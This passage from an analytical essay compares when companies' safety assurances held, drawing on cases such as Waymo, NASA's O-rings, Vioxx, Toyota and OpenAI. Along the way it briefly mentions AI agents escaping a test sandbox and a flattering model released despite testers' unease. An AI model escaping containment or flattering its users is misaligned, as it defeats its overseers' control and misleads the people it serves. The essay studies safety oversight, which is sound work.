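Builders' confidence tends to be sounder when they get **quick feedback that measures the harm itself**. Waymo learns of crashes soon after they happen and counts injuries directly, whereas Meta counted views of harmful content. NASA got quick feedback by inspecting recovered boosters after each flight, but the inspections measured erosion, and each safe return made the erosion seem less important. OpenAI's sandbox fits this pattern less well, because staff saw agents escaping and kept testing. Celebrex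 is also an exception, because its narrow assurance held even though the feedback took more than a decade.

**Testers can stop a release.** An independent board could recommend ending Merck's APPROVe trial, and Merck withdrew Vioxx within days. OpenAI's expert testers had no such power in April 2025, and managers released the flattering model despite the testers' unease. Yet people with authority may not use it. NASA's launch reviews were meant to stop unsafe flights but repeatedly approved flights despite O-ring damage, and OpenAI's on-call staff advised in June 2026 that the agents' test could continue. The starting assumption may matter more than formal power. Boisjoly had to prove that launching was dangerous, while OpenAI's new rule requires staff to pause unless they can show that a serious alert is false.

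Outsiders can better check a builder's assurances when they can see the relevant data. The University of Michigan used its own patients' records to show that Epic's first alarm was weak. But the available material has to cover the risk in question. Outsiders could not have found Waymo's school bus violations in its published crash data, and NASA's engineers had Toyota's main source code but not the code for the processor that was supposed to catch its failures.

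**Dissent needs to reach the people who decide.** OpenAI's sandbox case supports this, because the staff who handled the July alert had not learned how serious the earlier message board was. But in six of the failures, the people in charge heard the objection and went ahead. Béjar emailed Zuckerberg directly, and Merck's own head of research doubted that naproxen could explain all the heart attacks. Somebody must therefore also be required to answer the objection with evidence. After Columbia, NASA tried to provide a better route for dissent by creating a separate safety authority in 2004. *JSC Safety and Mission Assurance Space Shuttle Program Legacy Report* (Johnson, 2012) credits it with improving appeals by dissenting staff, although that was NASA's safety organization assessing its own reform.

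The table probably understates the value of dissent. When an objection stops a dangerous product, there is no accident and usually no public record, so successful dissent is much harder to find than dissent that managers ignored.

### What an outsider can observe beforehand

Anyone can check whether a claim could be shown false by reading it. The claim should name the harm, the people and conditions it covers, and a result that would prove it wrong. Outsiders can also find out whether data are available by asking for them. A refusal does not show that the claim is false, but it leaves them relying on the company's word.

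Judging the tests takes more expertise. A buyer can ask how often the test would pass a product known to be unsafe, and whether it covers the exact version on sale. A buyer can also see whether a published number is a count of injuries or of something easier to measure, but usually cannot see how quickly reports reach the company or how many are lost.

The remaining two conditions are hard to see from outside. A company can publish a rule that lets its safety staff block a release, but outsiders can't tell from the rule whether staff would dare to use it. Examples of delayed or cancelled releases would be more useful evidence, especially if they cost the company money. Outsiders usually learn of dissent only through former employees, lawsuits or investigations, when the harm may already have happened. A regulator with the power to interview staff confidentially could learn of the dissent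 sooner.

Edmondson's study suggests that a company that never reports a near miss may have either an unusually safe product or a poor system for finding problems. An outsider can ask the company to describe a recent problem its own staff found and how the company responded. Waymo could name its first known school bus violation, although finding it early did not guarantee a good fix.

### What so few cases cannot prove

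Three successes are a very small sample. Even if assurances that met the three conditions held only 37% of the time, all three would still hold about one time in twenty. Most of the cases in the table became well known because something went wrong, so the table can't be used to estimate a general failure rate.

The method also partly accounts for this pattern. Confirming that an assurance held requires a good test and access to data, so claims that lacked them could only be classed as failed, unsupported or unresolved. Some of those claims may be true, perhaps including Toyota's about its throttle electronics.

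Good safety results may also make companies more open. Waymo has good reason to publish crash data when the results are favourable, and a company with worse results may prefer to keep them private. Openness would then be a sign of a safe product without making the product safer. These explanations are hard to separate because nobody randomly assigned the companies to be open or secretive, whereas researchers in Gujarat used random assignment to study auditors.

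Hindsight also affects the ratings. A fairer study would have people rate each assurance on the day the company gave it, then compare those ratings with the results several years later.
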